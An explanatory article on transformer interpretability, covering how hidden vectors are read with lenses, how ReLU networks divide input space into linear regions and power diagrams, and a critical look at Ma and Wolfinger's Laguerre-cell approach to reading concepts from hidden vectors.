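# Splitting transformer layers into piecewise-linear flow and attention transport, and reading concepts from hidden vectors

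## What is a hidden vector, and why is it hard to say what it means?

A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. For each piece, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden vector, which every layer revises. Anyone with the model's weights can print these numbers and retrace the arithmetic behind them, but it is hard to say what they mean. Researchers disagree even on whether a hidden vector from the middle of the network has one correct meaning. They study the question mainly with lenses, which are methods that turn a hidden vector into a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary, so that a person can read the highest-scoring entries as words.

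### From prompt to prediction

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, stacks of layers in which each position in the text can use information from itself and earlier positions but not later ones. The model first splits a prompt into tokens, the units of its vocabulary, which can be whole words or fragments. The prompt "The capital of France is" becomes five tokens, one per word. A leading space counts as part of a token, so "Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are separate vocabulary entries with separate scores.

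Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table of numbers called the embedding matrix, and the model starts by looking up the rows for the five tokens. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) examines a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 1,600 numbers in each row. At this point the vector for "is" contains nothing about France. It would be the same in any other sentence, except that some models add information about the token's position.

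The layers then change each vector by addition. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the result as a residual stream: at each token position there is a running sum, which begins as the embedding and to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two blocks, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, so one layer's work on one vector h comes to

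h_next = h + attention update + MLP update

Each layer adds to h without overwriting it, so a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding its negative. We write vectors as rows, so a matrix multiplies from the right, as in h W. Elhage and colleagues use columns, which reverses the order of every product.

Before each block, most modern models normalise a copy of the vector, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then apply learned scale factors. Because of the division, doubling every number in h leaves the normalised copy, x, practically unchanged. Normalising the copy does not change the size of the running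 sum itself.

Information about "France" can reach the position of "is" only through attention. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. From the normalised vector x at each position, a head computes a query x W_Q, a key x W_K and a value x W_V, using three matrices that stay fixed after training. To update "is", the head takes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at each of the five positions, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in a key. A softmax turns the five scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the scores were 0, 1, 0, 3 and 1, "France" would get a weight of about 0.73, "capital" and "is" about 0.10 each, and the other two about 0.04 each.

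A causal mask removes later positions from this calculation. "France" can attend to "The", "capital", "of" and itself, but not to "is". "The" can attend only to itself, so its single weight is always 1.

The head now adds up the values in proportion to the weights and multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream. Since the value and output matrices always act one after the other, their product W_V W_O works as a single matrix, the value-output map W_VO. For the token at position i, with a_ij as the weight on position j,

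attention update = sum over heads, and over positions j up to i, of a_ij x_j W_VO

Each head has its own attention weights and its own W_VO. Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula separates how much each position contributes, which the queries and keys determine, from what it contributes, which the value-output map determines. If the attention weights were fixed, the update would be linear in the normalised vectors. But the weights also depend on the vectors through the softmax, which makes attention nonlinear.

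The MLP block comes next and handles each position on its own. It normalises the new sum, h plus the attention update, and in its basic form computes

MLP update = g(x W_in) W_out

where x is now the normalised copy of that new sum. W_in maps the vector to a wider one (four times as wide is typical, according to Elhage and colleagues), g acts on each entry separately, and W_out maps the result back. The simplest choice of g is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Most recent models use smooth functions instead.

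After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives the logits, one score per token, which a softmax turns into probabilities. In Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft with 32 layers, the most probable token at the position of "is" is " Paris", including the leading space.

### No agreed reading for the vectors in between

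The last hidden vector has a definite reading because the model itself applies the unembedding to it. A vector from layer 12 goes into the next block instead, and no part of the network converts it into words.

In 2020 nostalgebraist applied the unembedding to the middle layers of GPT-2, a method known as the logit lens. The early layers mostly gave nonsense or crude guesses, and the guesses improved in later layers. For the fragment "We train GPT-3, an aut", the guess at some layers was "oreceptor" before it changed to the correct "oregressive". The method became popular, but nostalgebraist warned from the start that it captures only part of what the vectors contain.

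The logit lens is not guaranteed to give a sensible result. A network could carry out exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer. The vectors would keep all their information, but the unembedding would return gibberish at every layer except the last. In nostalgebraist's tentative explanation, trained transformers avoid this because residual connections make it easy to leave a vector unchanged, and because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. This tendency varies in strength. *LatentLens* (2026) notes that the logit lens tends to work best in later layers and that its reliability differs a good deal from model to model.

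A middle vector may also hold information that doesn't help predict the next word at its own position, because later positions can draw on it through attention. Elhage and colleagues suspect that parts of the residual stream often serve tokens other than the current one. One of nostalgebraist's tests is consistent with this. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began the same phrase again. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the logit lens ranked the word low until the very last layers. Before those layers, the network must have carried the word, at that position or an earlier one, in a form other than a leading guess about what comes next.

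Different lenses can give very different readings of the same vectors. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran three of them on Phi-2 with the prompt about France. Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden vector into the processing of a separate prompt and takes the next token as the reading, gave "Paris" from the 6th layer onwards. The logit lens and Ma and Wolfinger's own method did so only from around the 24th or 25th. For about eighteen layers, more than half the network, the reading therefore depends on the lens. Possibly neither reading is wrong, since a model may be able to extract "Paris" from a vector with the help of a suitable prompt long before that vector resembles its final form. In that case, asking what the vector means could be asking either what the model can extract from it or how closely it resembles its final form.

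Researchers therefore judge lenses indirectly. Some check whether a lens can extract a known attribute of the thing a text describes. Others measure how close the lens's output comes to the model's final prediction, usually with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A lens that returned the final answer from every layer would score perfectly on this second test but reveal nothing about the intermediate steps. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar complaint from the developers of a rival method, who say that lenses that learn to match the final output can "skip ahead" past the intermediate representations.

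Causal experiments, in which a researcher alters a vector and watches the output, give firmer evidence. Pettyjohn and colleagues point out that a lens only observes and cannot establish a mechanism without such methods. But even a successful intervention can show that a direction in the vector affects the model's output without showing that the lens attached the right word to it. Ma calls this difficulty circular in *Is there even a ground-truth for LLMs’ internal representations?*, because confirming that a lens gives the true meaning would require already knowing that meaning, or finding that two independent methods agree on it.

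### What "training-free" means

A lens is training-free if its readings require no fitted parameters. The logit lens is training-free because it reuses the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. The standard contrast is the tuned lens, described in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). It uses an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, trained for each block of a frozen model to convert the hidden vector into a form that the unembedding can decode. For vectors of d numbers, each map has d² + d parameters, or nearly 17 million at a width of 4,096. Training needs no human labels because the target is the model's own final prediction, but this choice assumes that a middle vector ought to resemble the end result.

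Whether the Jacobian lens counts as training-free depends on how strictly the term is defined. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change in a hidden vector shifts the final vectors at the same and later positions, and averaged the resulting matrices of derivatives over a thousand prompts. Pettyjohn and colleagues class the lens as training-free, and it involves no optimisation. Ma objects that it still has to be fitted to a collection of prompts, that the choice of prompts affects the reading, and that a fit on 100 prompts took 51 minutes on one GPU. Under a strict definition, Ma's argument is stronger, since the lens uses a matrix per layer estimated from data. Patchscopes needs no such matrix, but the user has to choose the second prompt, and its wording can change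 the reading.

Using a lens that needs no training saves compute and removes one source of arbitrariness, but the reading can still be wrong. The logit lens needs no training data or prompt and returns exactly one ranking of the vocabulary for each vector, but in the early layers that ranking is often meaningless.

### A proposal from 2026

Ma and Wolfinger, who work at the statistics-software company JMP Statistical Discovery, propose reading the meaning of a hidden vector from what the model's remaining layers do to it. Their preprint, dated July 14, 2026, starts from networks built with ReLUs, which act as one affine map within each of many regions of their input space. It splits the effect of attention on a token into static flow, which is the path a hidden vector takes when every head attends only to that vector's own position, and transport, which is the displacement that the other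 tokens cause. Their readout, the Geometric Lens, sets the transport to zero in all remaining layers, runs the vector through them alone, and labels it with the token that ranks highest at the end. In their example, the token "is" flows to "a" by itself and reaches "Paris" only with transport from the earlier words. Ma calls the resulting label the ground truth for a hidden vector, but adds that the most useful lens for a given task may well be a different one. The tests are modest in scale, covering six open models with at most about nine billion parameters. Ma and Wolfinger compared lenses on Phi-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used Pythia-70M and Gemma-3-270M in other experiments. They leave causal intervention to future work.

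## How does a ReLU network divide its input space into regions?

Ma and Wolfinger's proposal builds on the older fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many straight-sided regions and acts as a single affine map within each one. Real language models don't have this property exactly, because they use softmax attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions.

### One activation pattern, one affine map

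A ReLU unit is on when the number it receives is positive, and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the record of which units are on for a given input. For a fixed pattern, the network computes an affine function of its input.

Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, express this with a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. In row notation, with v as the input vector, a hidden layer computes

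ReLU(v W_1 + b_1) = (v W_1 + b_1) D_1

where D_1 has a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying by D_1 keeps some entries and sets the others to zero. With a second hidden layer and a linear output layer, the whole network becomes

output = ((v W_1 + b_1) D_1 W_2 + b_2) D_2 W_3 + b_3

Multiplying this out gives output = v A + c, where

A = W_1 D_1 W_2 D_2 W_3

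c = b_1 D_1 W_2 D_2 W_3 + b_2 D_2 W_3 + b_3

All inputs with the same activation pattern have the same D_1 and D_2, and therefore the same A and c. To find this local map at one input, a researcher runs the network once, notes which units are on, and multiplies the matrices.

The pattern also determines the shape of the region. A first-layer unit is on where a linear inequality in v holds. Once the first-layer pattern is fixed, the input to each second-layer unit is also affine in v, so that unit's state gives another linear inequality. The same holds in later layers, and the points that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex set with flat sides. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls this set an activation region and distinguishes it from a linear region, which is a maximal connected set of inputs with a single affine map. If every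 unit in some later layer is off, the output no longer depends on the earlier units, and several activation regions merge into one linear region, which need not be convex.

In practice, there is little difference between the points where a unit switches and the points where the slope of the output changes. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, counted both along straight segments through the input space of small networks. The counts agreed on 159,094 of 159,100 segments, and Özkan and Hirsch attribute the six exceptions to slope changes too small for their numerical test to detect.

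Stacking layers preserves the property, because one affine map followed by another is again affine:

(v A + c) B + d = v (A B) + (c B + d)

Residual connections preserve it too. If a block computes h A + c in some region and the network adds the result to h, the new vector is

h + (h A + c) = h (A + I) + c

where I is the identity matrix. Since the added h has the same slope everywhere, the addition itself neither creates nor removes a boundary. It does change the vector that the next layer receives, and so it can move the boundaries of later units. Ma and Wolfinger rely on this step when they extend the piecewise-linear picture from ordinary layered networks to the MLP blocks of a transformer.

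### Three units and seven regions

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, three hidden units and one output:

r1 = ReLU(x), r2 = ReLU(y), r3 = ReLU(x + y − 1)

output = r1 + r2 − 2 r3

The units switch between off and on at the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1. Three units with two states each allow eight patterns, but "off, off, on" is impossible because x + y − 1 is at most −1 when neither x nor y is positive. The lines cut the plane into seven regions, one for each remaining pattern.

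| r1, r2, r3 | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | x and y negative | 0 |
| on, off, off | x positive, y negative, x + y below 1 | x |
| off, on, off | x negative, y positive, x + y below 1 | y |
| on, on, off | x and y positive, x + y below 1 | x + y |
| on, off, on | x positive, y negative, x + y above 1 | 2 − x − 2y |
| off, on, on | x negative, y positive, x + y above 1 | 2 − 2x − y |
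| on, on, on | x and y positive, x + y above 1 | 2 − x − y |

At the point (0.2, 0.3) the three units receive 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5. The third is off, so D_1 has the diagonal 1, 1, 0. Both entries of A are 1, c is 0, and the output is x + y = 0.5. At (1, 1) all three units receive 1, so D_1 is the identity. Each input now reaches the output by two paths, one with weight 1 and one through r3 with weight −2, so both entries of A are −1. The third unit's bias of −1, multiplied by −2, gives c = 2. The output is 2 − x − y = 0.

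Both formulas give 1 on the line x + y = 1, so the output bends there but does not jump. The line can be crossed in three places, and crossing it from below at any of them subtracts 2(x + y − 1) from the formula. Three units produce all seven local maps, so the maps are far from independent.

Pascanu and colleagues give the general count for a single layer. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet in a point, m lines divide the plane into m(m − 1)/2 + m + 1 regions. This is because a new line crosses the m lines already there, which cut it into m + 1 segments, and each segment splits one region in two. Three lines give 7 regions and twenty give 211, although twenty units have over a million conceivable on/off patterns.

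### How later layers fold and subdivide

Suppose a second-layer unit computes ReLU(r1 + r2 − 2 r3 − 0.5). It switches on or off where the output of the first network equals 0.5. Where x and y are both positive, this happens on the lines x + y = 0.5 and x + y = 1.5. The new boundary is straight within each old region and bends where it crosses an old line. Here it has two separate pieces, which split six of the seven regions, all except the one where the output is always 0, and raise the total to 13. A fourth unit in the first layer would have added one straight line and raised the total to at most 11.

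*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) follows earlier work in calling such a boundary a bent hyperplane. In the paper's figure, the boundary of a single second-layer unit forms a ring around the central region and splits each of the other six in two, which again makes 13 regions.

The boundary comes in two pieces because the second-layer unit receives the same number from different inputs, such as (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75). *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) compares this to folding a sheet of paper. Since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, four units are enough to compute the absolute values of x and y. This folds the plane along both axes and lays its four quadrants on top of one another. If the next layer places a boundary line on the folded sheet, a copy of the line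 appears in each quadrant after unfolding.

They used repeated folding to show how many regions depth makes possible. For n_0 inputs and L hidden layers of widths n_1 to n_L, none of them narrower than the input, some choice of weights gives at least

(⌊n_1/n_0⌋ × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/n_0⌋)^(n_0) × [C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, n_0)]

regions. The half-brackets mean rounding down, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Each layer before the last folds every input coordinate ⌊n_i/n_0⌋ times, so the first factor counts the copies lying on top of one another. The second factor is the number of regions into which the last layer cuts the folded sheet, and every copy inherits those cuts.

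With two inputs and two layers of four units, the formula gives 4 × 11 = 44 regions, whereas a single layer of eight units can produce at most 37. Three layers of four units give 176, compared with at most 79 for a single layer of twelve. Pascanu and colleagues had already reported these figures for the special case of layers twice as wide as the input. Ten layers of four units can produce at least 2,883,584 regions, while a single layer of forty units can produce at most 821. Any ReLU network with N hidden units can have at most 2^N regions, the number of conceivable activation patterns.

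### Far fewer regions in practice

These formulas describe weights chosen to fold the space as often as possible. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to such weights do not destroy the regions, so random weights could in principle produce just as many, but the probability may be tiny. Hanin and Rolnick studied what networks typically do. The earlier of their two papers, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), finds that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of neurons times the length of the line. Each neuron adds a roughly constant number of regions whichever layer it is in, so a new layer does not multiply the number already there.

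For inputs with n dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick then proved that the average number of activation regions per unit of volume, measured in a sufficiently large cube, is at most

(T N)^n / n!

where N is the number of neurons (at least n) and T is a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. The formula has the same form as the count for a single wide layer, about N^n / n!, and depth does not appear in it. Their explanation is that many regions can arise only if a typical neuron switches on and off repeatedly as the input moves. This takes either very large gradients or very well coordinated ones, and neither is likely at initialisation or easy to learn by gradient descent.

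The theorem does not guarantee that T stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick tested this by training networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and counting the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, fell slightly and recovered, and did not grow exponentially over 20 epochs. For three layers of 20 units, N²/2 is 1,800, while by Montúfar and colleagues' formula, suitable weights could produce at least 2.1 million regions in such a plane. The count also stayed close to its initial value in networks that had to memorise random labels, a task for which more regions would help. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that shallow networks have slightly more regions than deep ones.

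Switches can move considerably during training even when their total number stays stable. Özkan and Hirsch trained networks with two layers of 64 units to separate malignant from benign breast tumours, and counted switches along segments between pairs of held-out cases. On average, the number of switches fell during training by 24.1% along segments joining two malignant cases and by 22.5% along those joining two benign cases, but rose by 18.6% along those joining a malignant and a benign case. The number fell by only 4.3% along segments between random points unrelated to the data. The changes between real cases had the same direction in all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights. All 50 used one data set of 569 cases, so the result may not carry over to other tasks, let alone to language models.

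### Each layer as a power diagram

The regions of a single layer can also be described by distances. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* that every layer with ReLUs or similar units divides its own input space into a power diagram, which generalises the Voronoi diagram. In a Voronoi diagram, every cell has a centre, and a point belongs to the cell whose centre is nearest. In a power diagram, each cell also has a weight, and a point belongs to the cell for which the squared distance to the centre, minus the weight, is smallest. Raising a cell's weight therefore enlarges it at the expense of its neighbours.

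For a ReLU layer, each conceivable activation pattern has a candidate cell with

centre μ = the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on

weight = ‖μ‖² + 2β, where β is the sum of those units' biases

This works because ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z. For an input v, the numbers received by the units that a pattern marks as on add up to v · μ + β. The correct pattern makes this sum as large as possible, since marking a unit with a negative input as on would lower it. The squared distance from v to μ, minus the weight, equals ‖v‖² − 2(v · μ + β). Since ‖v‖² is the same for every pattern, the correct pattern gives the smallest value.

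In the three-unit network, "on, on, off" has its centre at (1, 1) and weight 2. The impossible pattern "off, off, on" has the same centre, because the third unit's weight vector is (1, 1), but its bias of −1 lowers the weight to 0. Since the second cell has the same centre as the first but a smaller weight, it contains no points. A centre can also lie outside its own cell, which *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) attributes to the weights. Here, the point (1, 1) lies in the region where all three units are on.

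The second layer of a deep network has a power diagram in the space of first-layer outputs. Each first-layer region has its own affine map into that space, and tracing the diagram back through this map subdivides the region. Each further layer subdivides the pieces in the same way, so a deep network does not generally form one power diagram. Balestriero and colleagues call the resulting partition a power diagram subdivision, and their analysis includes networks with residual connections. Ma and Wolfinger apply the same geometry to the output layer of a language model, where the cells, called Laguerre cells, belong to vocabulary tokens.

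### Listing the regions exactly

One can find every region of a small network. Gaines and Bi start from the activation pattern of any input and write down one inequality per unit. Many of these inequalities are redundant because the others imply them. A linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, identifies the ones that form a side of the region. The neighbouring region across each side has a pattern that differs in exactly one unit, and the search continues from there until it finds no new regions.

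They applied this to networks trained on artificial clusters of points. With four inputs, one layer of 16 units gave 2,517 regions and four such layers gave about 624,000. With five inputs, the four-layer network had about 5 million. For a network with 128 units, trained to predict Californian house prices from eight inputs, they could not list every region and stopped the search after 8 million. A hidden vector in the version of GPT-2 that nostalgebraist examined has 1,600 entries, too many to expect to map its whole space this way. Finding the local map at a single vector still takes little computation, since it needs only the pattern at that vector.

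Gaines and Bi also proved that, for almost all weights, a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the input dimension, however wide or deep the network is. In the three-unit example, the lines consist of nine pieces, each shared by two of the seven regions, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6 neighbours per region, against a limit of 4. Regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, which Gaines and Bi cannot yet fully explain. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks. They say they cannot yet describe how skip connections (another name for residual connections) affect the arrangement, so the theorem does not apply directly to the MLP blocks of a transformer.

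### Why a count of regions says nothing about meaning

Researchers count regions to measure a network's expressive power, meaning how complicated a function it can represent. A network with more flat pieces can follow a curved boundary more closely. Pascanu and colleagues treat the count as an upper bound on flexibility, because the pieces share parameters and the network cannot adjust each one separately. They regard this as an advantage, since a deep network with millions of independent pieces would badly overfit its training data. Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026) apply the measure to transformers in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, showing that transformers can approximate piecewise-linear functions whose number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

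The number of regions doesn't depend on what the inputs and outputs stand for. If a classifier has one output for "cat" and one for "dog", swapping the two columns of its last weight matrix leaves every region unchanged but swaps its "cat" and "dog" predictions.

The borders of the regions also need not be where the answer changes. Suppose we count the three-unit network's output as "yes" when it exceeds 0.5 and "no" otherwise. The border between "yes" and "no" then runs through the interior of six of the seven regions. Moving the input from (−0.1, −1) to (0.1, −1) takes it into a new region and raises the output from 0 to 0.1, but the answer stays "no".

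Ma and Wolfinger accept that counting regions does not by itself make a network interpretable. They instead label each region with a token. Whether these labels correspond to concepts is a separate, empirical question.

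## What is a concept at the output, and how is it carried back to earlier layers?

A model turns vectors into words only at the unembedding, so labeling regions with words has to start there. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as the set of final vectors for which a particular token has the highest logit, then trace that set back through the layers.

### The highest logit is the nearest cell

Let z be the last hidden vector after the final normalisation. The unembedding gives token j the score

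logit_j = W_j · z + b_j

where W_j is the token's column of the unembedding matrix (its unembedding vector) and b_j is a constant, the output bias. Ma and Wolfinger give each token a centre and a weight:

centre c_j = W_j / 2

weight ν_j = b_j + ‖W_j‖² / 4

In a power diagram, z belongs to the cell with the smallest squared distance minus weight. Multiplying out the square gives

‖z − c_j‖² − ν_j = ‖z‖² − W_j · z + ‖W_j‖²/4 − b_j − ‖W_j‖²/4 = ‖z‖² − W_j · z − b_j

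The last two terms are the logit with its sign reversed. Since ‖z‖² is the same for every token, the nearest cell in this sense belongs to the token with the highest logit.

Suppose a toy model's final vector has a single entry z, and its vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. Token A has a constant logit of 4, and token B has the logit 2z − 1. The formulas give A a centre of 0 and a weight of 4, and B a centre of 1 and a weight of 0. At z = 1 the logits are 4 and 1, so A has the higher logit even though z is at B's centre. The logits are equal at z = 2.5, so A's cell lies below that point and B's lies above it.

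Ma and Wolfinger note that current models usually have no output bias. Without one, multiplying z by any positive number scales every logit equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, so each cell is a cone with its tip at the origin, and whether z lies in it depends only on z's direction. A concept defined as a cell is still a region, but in these models the region is a set of directions. This makes it closer to the older idea of a concept as a single direction than the paper's contrast between the two suggests.

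### What the geometry adds

The diagram contains no information beyond the logits. Any linear output layer produces such a diagram, even with random weights, so having one is not evidence that a model has organised its vocabulary by meaning.

A token's cell is the set of vectors that satisfy one linear inequality for each other token, so it is convex. If two vectors lie in the cell for " dog", so does every vector on the straight line between them. Any two cells are linearly separable, because the vectors where their tokens tie form a flat border with one cell on each side. This holds for related tokens, such as " dog" and " cat", and for unrelated ones, such as " dog" and " the".

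Ma and Wolfinger define a category as a union of cells. For example, "pet" is the union of the cells for "dog", "cat", "bird" and other pets. Not every pair of categories can be separated by a single cut. Suppose three tokens have the logits −z, 1 and z. Their cells are z below −1, z between −1 and 1, and z above 1, and no single cut separates the middle cell from a category made of the outer two. If we lower the constant from 1 to 0, the middle token never has the strictly largest logit and its cell is empty, so a vocabulary can have fewer nonempty cells than tokens.

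For larger cases, the paper derives an exact test. A category lies on one side of a flat cut only if, for every cell in the category, some non-negative combination of that cell's inequalities implies the inequality for the cut. Finding such combinations for both categories at once is a linear program. The paper's version requires a positive margin, which rules out any two categories with a shared border. A margin of zero would fix this. With 141 words and a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, the program has about 7 million unknowns, and the experiments use a substitute that requires less computation.

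A vector's cell also doesn't show how far the top token's logit exceeds the second. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats tokens as regions of the final space, and measures how many hidden vectors lie close to a border, where the top two logits are nearly equal. In six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the share of such vectors grew roughly in proportion to the width of the strip around the borders. Models of every size had a core of vectors close to a border. For these vectors, the cell's token is a poor summary of what the model predicts, since a tiny change to the vector would move it into another cell.

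### Cells, directions and lattices

Most earlier work treats a concept as a direction, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) restates a definition by Kiho Park and colleagues, in which a direction represents a yes-or-no attribute if moving a final vector along it always makes the attribute more likely without changing the probability of any attribute that can vary independently. A direction for whether a person is male or female might move the prediction from "king" to "queen" in one context and from "actor" to "actress" in another. No single token stands for that attribute, so it has no cell of its own.

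The two definitions are compatible. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" change fastest along W_queen − W_king, which is also perpendicular to the border between the two cells. Unlike the definition of a cell, Park and colleagues' definition also requires the direction to work in every context and to leave unrelated attributes unchanged.

The definitions also differ in what they assume about distance. Xiong explains that adding the same vector to all the unembedding vectors doesn't change the model's probabilities. Neither does applying an invertible linear map to the unembedding vectors and the corresponding inverse map to the hidden vectors. Lengths and angles are therefore partly a matter of convention. Park and colleagues use the causal inner product, a convention that makes independent concepts perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes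 the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

Adding the same term to every logit doesn't alter which token wins, so the cells stay the same, but their centres and weights can change. In the toy model, adding 4z to both logits leaves every probability unchanged and the border at 2.5, but the centres move to 2 and 3, and both weights become 8. Because the weights are now equal, the Laguerre diagram is an ordinary Voronoi diagram. Any claim that these weights contain knowledge about concepts therefore depends on the particular unembedding vectors that training produced.

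Xiong instead defines a concept as the region where all of its attributes hold. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "lays eggs", has a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its vector lies beyond the threshold in that direction. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, so if "eagle" has all the attributes of "bird" plus "can hunt", the eagle region lies inside the bird region. Laguerre cells cannot nest like this because each final vector has one winning token, so the cells for " eagle" and " bird" do not overlap.

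Such concepts, ordered by inclusion, form a "lattice", meaning that any two have a largest common subconcept and a smallest common superconcept. Xiong proves that thresholded attributes always produce a lattice, but notes that this is a standard result once the table of objects and attributes is fixed. A random table would also produce one, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

For these, he took objects from WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind, and had GPT-4o propose the attributes and fill in the table. He then estimated a direction for each attribute from labelled examples. On the three physical domains (animals, plants and food), the directions recovered the table with F1 scores of about 78 to 83%, compared with 45 to 48% for random directions. F1 combines the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of true attributes found. Scores for events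 and cognition were lower, at about 70 to 75%.

To decide whether concept A falls under concept B, Xiong averages how strongly A shows each attribute, giving more weight to the attributes that are prominent in B:

inclusion(A in B) = Σ_m φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ_m φ(π_B(m))

Here π_A(m) is the average projection of A's vectors onto the direction for attribute m, σ is the logistic function, and φ(x) = log(1 + e^x). The resulting F1 scores against WordNet's hierarchy range from 57 to 77%, which is mostly well above chance but far from a clean hierarchy. Concept intersection may also be finding similar things instead of things that belong to both concepts. For "eagle" and "falcon", the top results include "hawk" and "osprey", which are neither.

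### One token per concept

Defining concepts as cells excludes ideas that need more than one token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to Park and colleagues' later method for concept hierarchies, which cannot represent "Babe Ruth" as a kind of "Baseball Player". The objection also applies to single Laguerre cells, and a union of cells doesn't help because the model outputs " Babe" and " Ruth" at different positions. Xiong avoids the problem for objects by averaging final hidden vectors over the tokens of a name and over its synonyms, so "German shepherd" and "alsatian" contribute to one vector.

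A single token can also serve several concepts. Ma and Wolfinger give the example of " dog", which can be the animal or the start of " dogma". One concept can also have several tokens. " Paris" and "Paris" without the space have separate cells, though few people would call them separate concepts. The safest reading of a cell is therefore that the model would output this token next. It is hard to say what further concept the cell for " the" could stand for.

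### Do cells separate categories better?

Ma and Wolfinger compared definitions with a probing test, assuming that a better definition should make two known categories easier to separate. They drew their categories from WordNet and kept only words that are single tokens with a leading space. For Phi-2, this left 93 animals, 48 plants, 498 cognition words and 1,302 events.

Each of 500 runs sampled equally many words from two categories, trained a linear classifier on 60% of them and measured its error on the rest. The classifier received each word in one of three forms. Categorical Geometry, after Park and colleagues, uses unembedding vectors whitened by a linear map, so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Lattice Geometry, after Xiong, uses final hidden vectors. Laguerre Geometry uses a point computed from the token's cell. The table gives the mean error rates.

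| Model and categories | Categorical | Lattice | Laguerre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, animal/plant | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| Gemma-2-2B, animal/plant | 0.087 | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-70M, animal/plant | 0.167 | 0.196 | 0.179 |
| Gemma-3-270M, animal/plant | 0.101 | 0.120 | 0.128 |
| Phi-2, event/cognition | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.180 |
| Gemma-2-2B, event/cognition | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.206 |
| Pythia-70M, event/cognition | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.193 |
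| Gemma-3-270M, event/cognition | 0.237 | 0.242 | 0.198 |

Randomly mixing the words of the two categories raised the error of all three methods to about 0.5, so the classifiers had been detecting a real difference between the categories. The Laguerre version wins only one of the four animal/plant comparisons, on Phi-2, and by a small margin. With 40 words from each category, as in the case that Ma and Wolfinger describe, a run has 32 test words, so the gap between 0.111 and 0.121 is about a third of a word. The runs also draw repeatedly from the same short lists. But on events and cognition, the Laguerre version wins on all four models, by as much as 0.048 on Pythia-70M, more than twice the spread between runs.

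Ma and Wolfinger credit the Laguerre weights for the improvement. The weights enter through an extra "lifted" coordinate, which they define as ‖c_j‖² − ν_j. Our own calculation shows that this coordinate cannot do what they need it to. Substituting their formulas for the centre and the weight gives

‖c_j‖² − ν_j = ‖W_j‖²/4 − b_j − ‖W_j‖²/4 = −b_j

The length of the unembedding vector cancels, leaving only the output bias. In a model without an output bias, the coordinate is zero for every word, so a classifier can learn nothing from it. The rest of the representation is presumably the centre, W_j/2, which is the unembedding vector at half its length. The comparison with Categorical Geometry would then be between plain and whitened vectors, and the results for events and cognition might mean only that whitening does harm there. Alternatively, the code may compute something other than the paper's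 formula. In a model with an output bias, the coordinate varies, but it reflects the constant added to each token's logit, not the extent of the token's cell.

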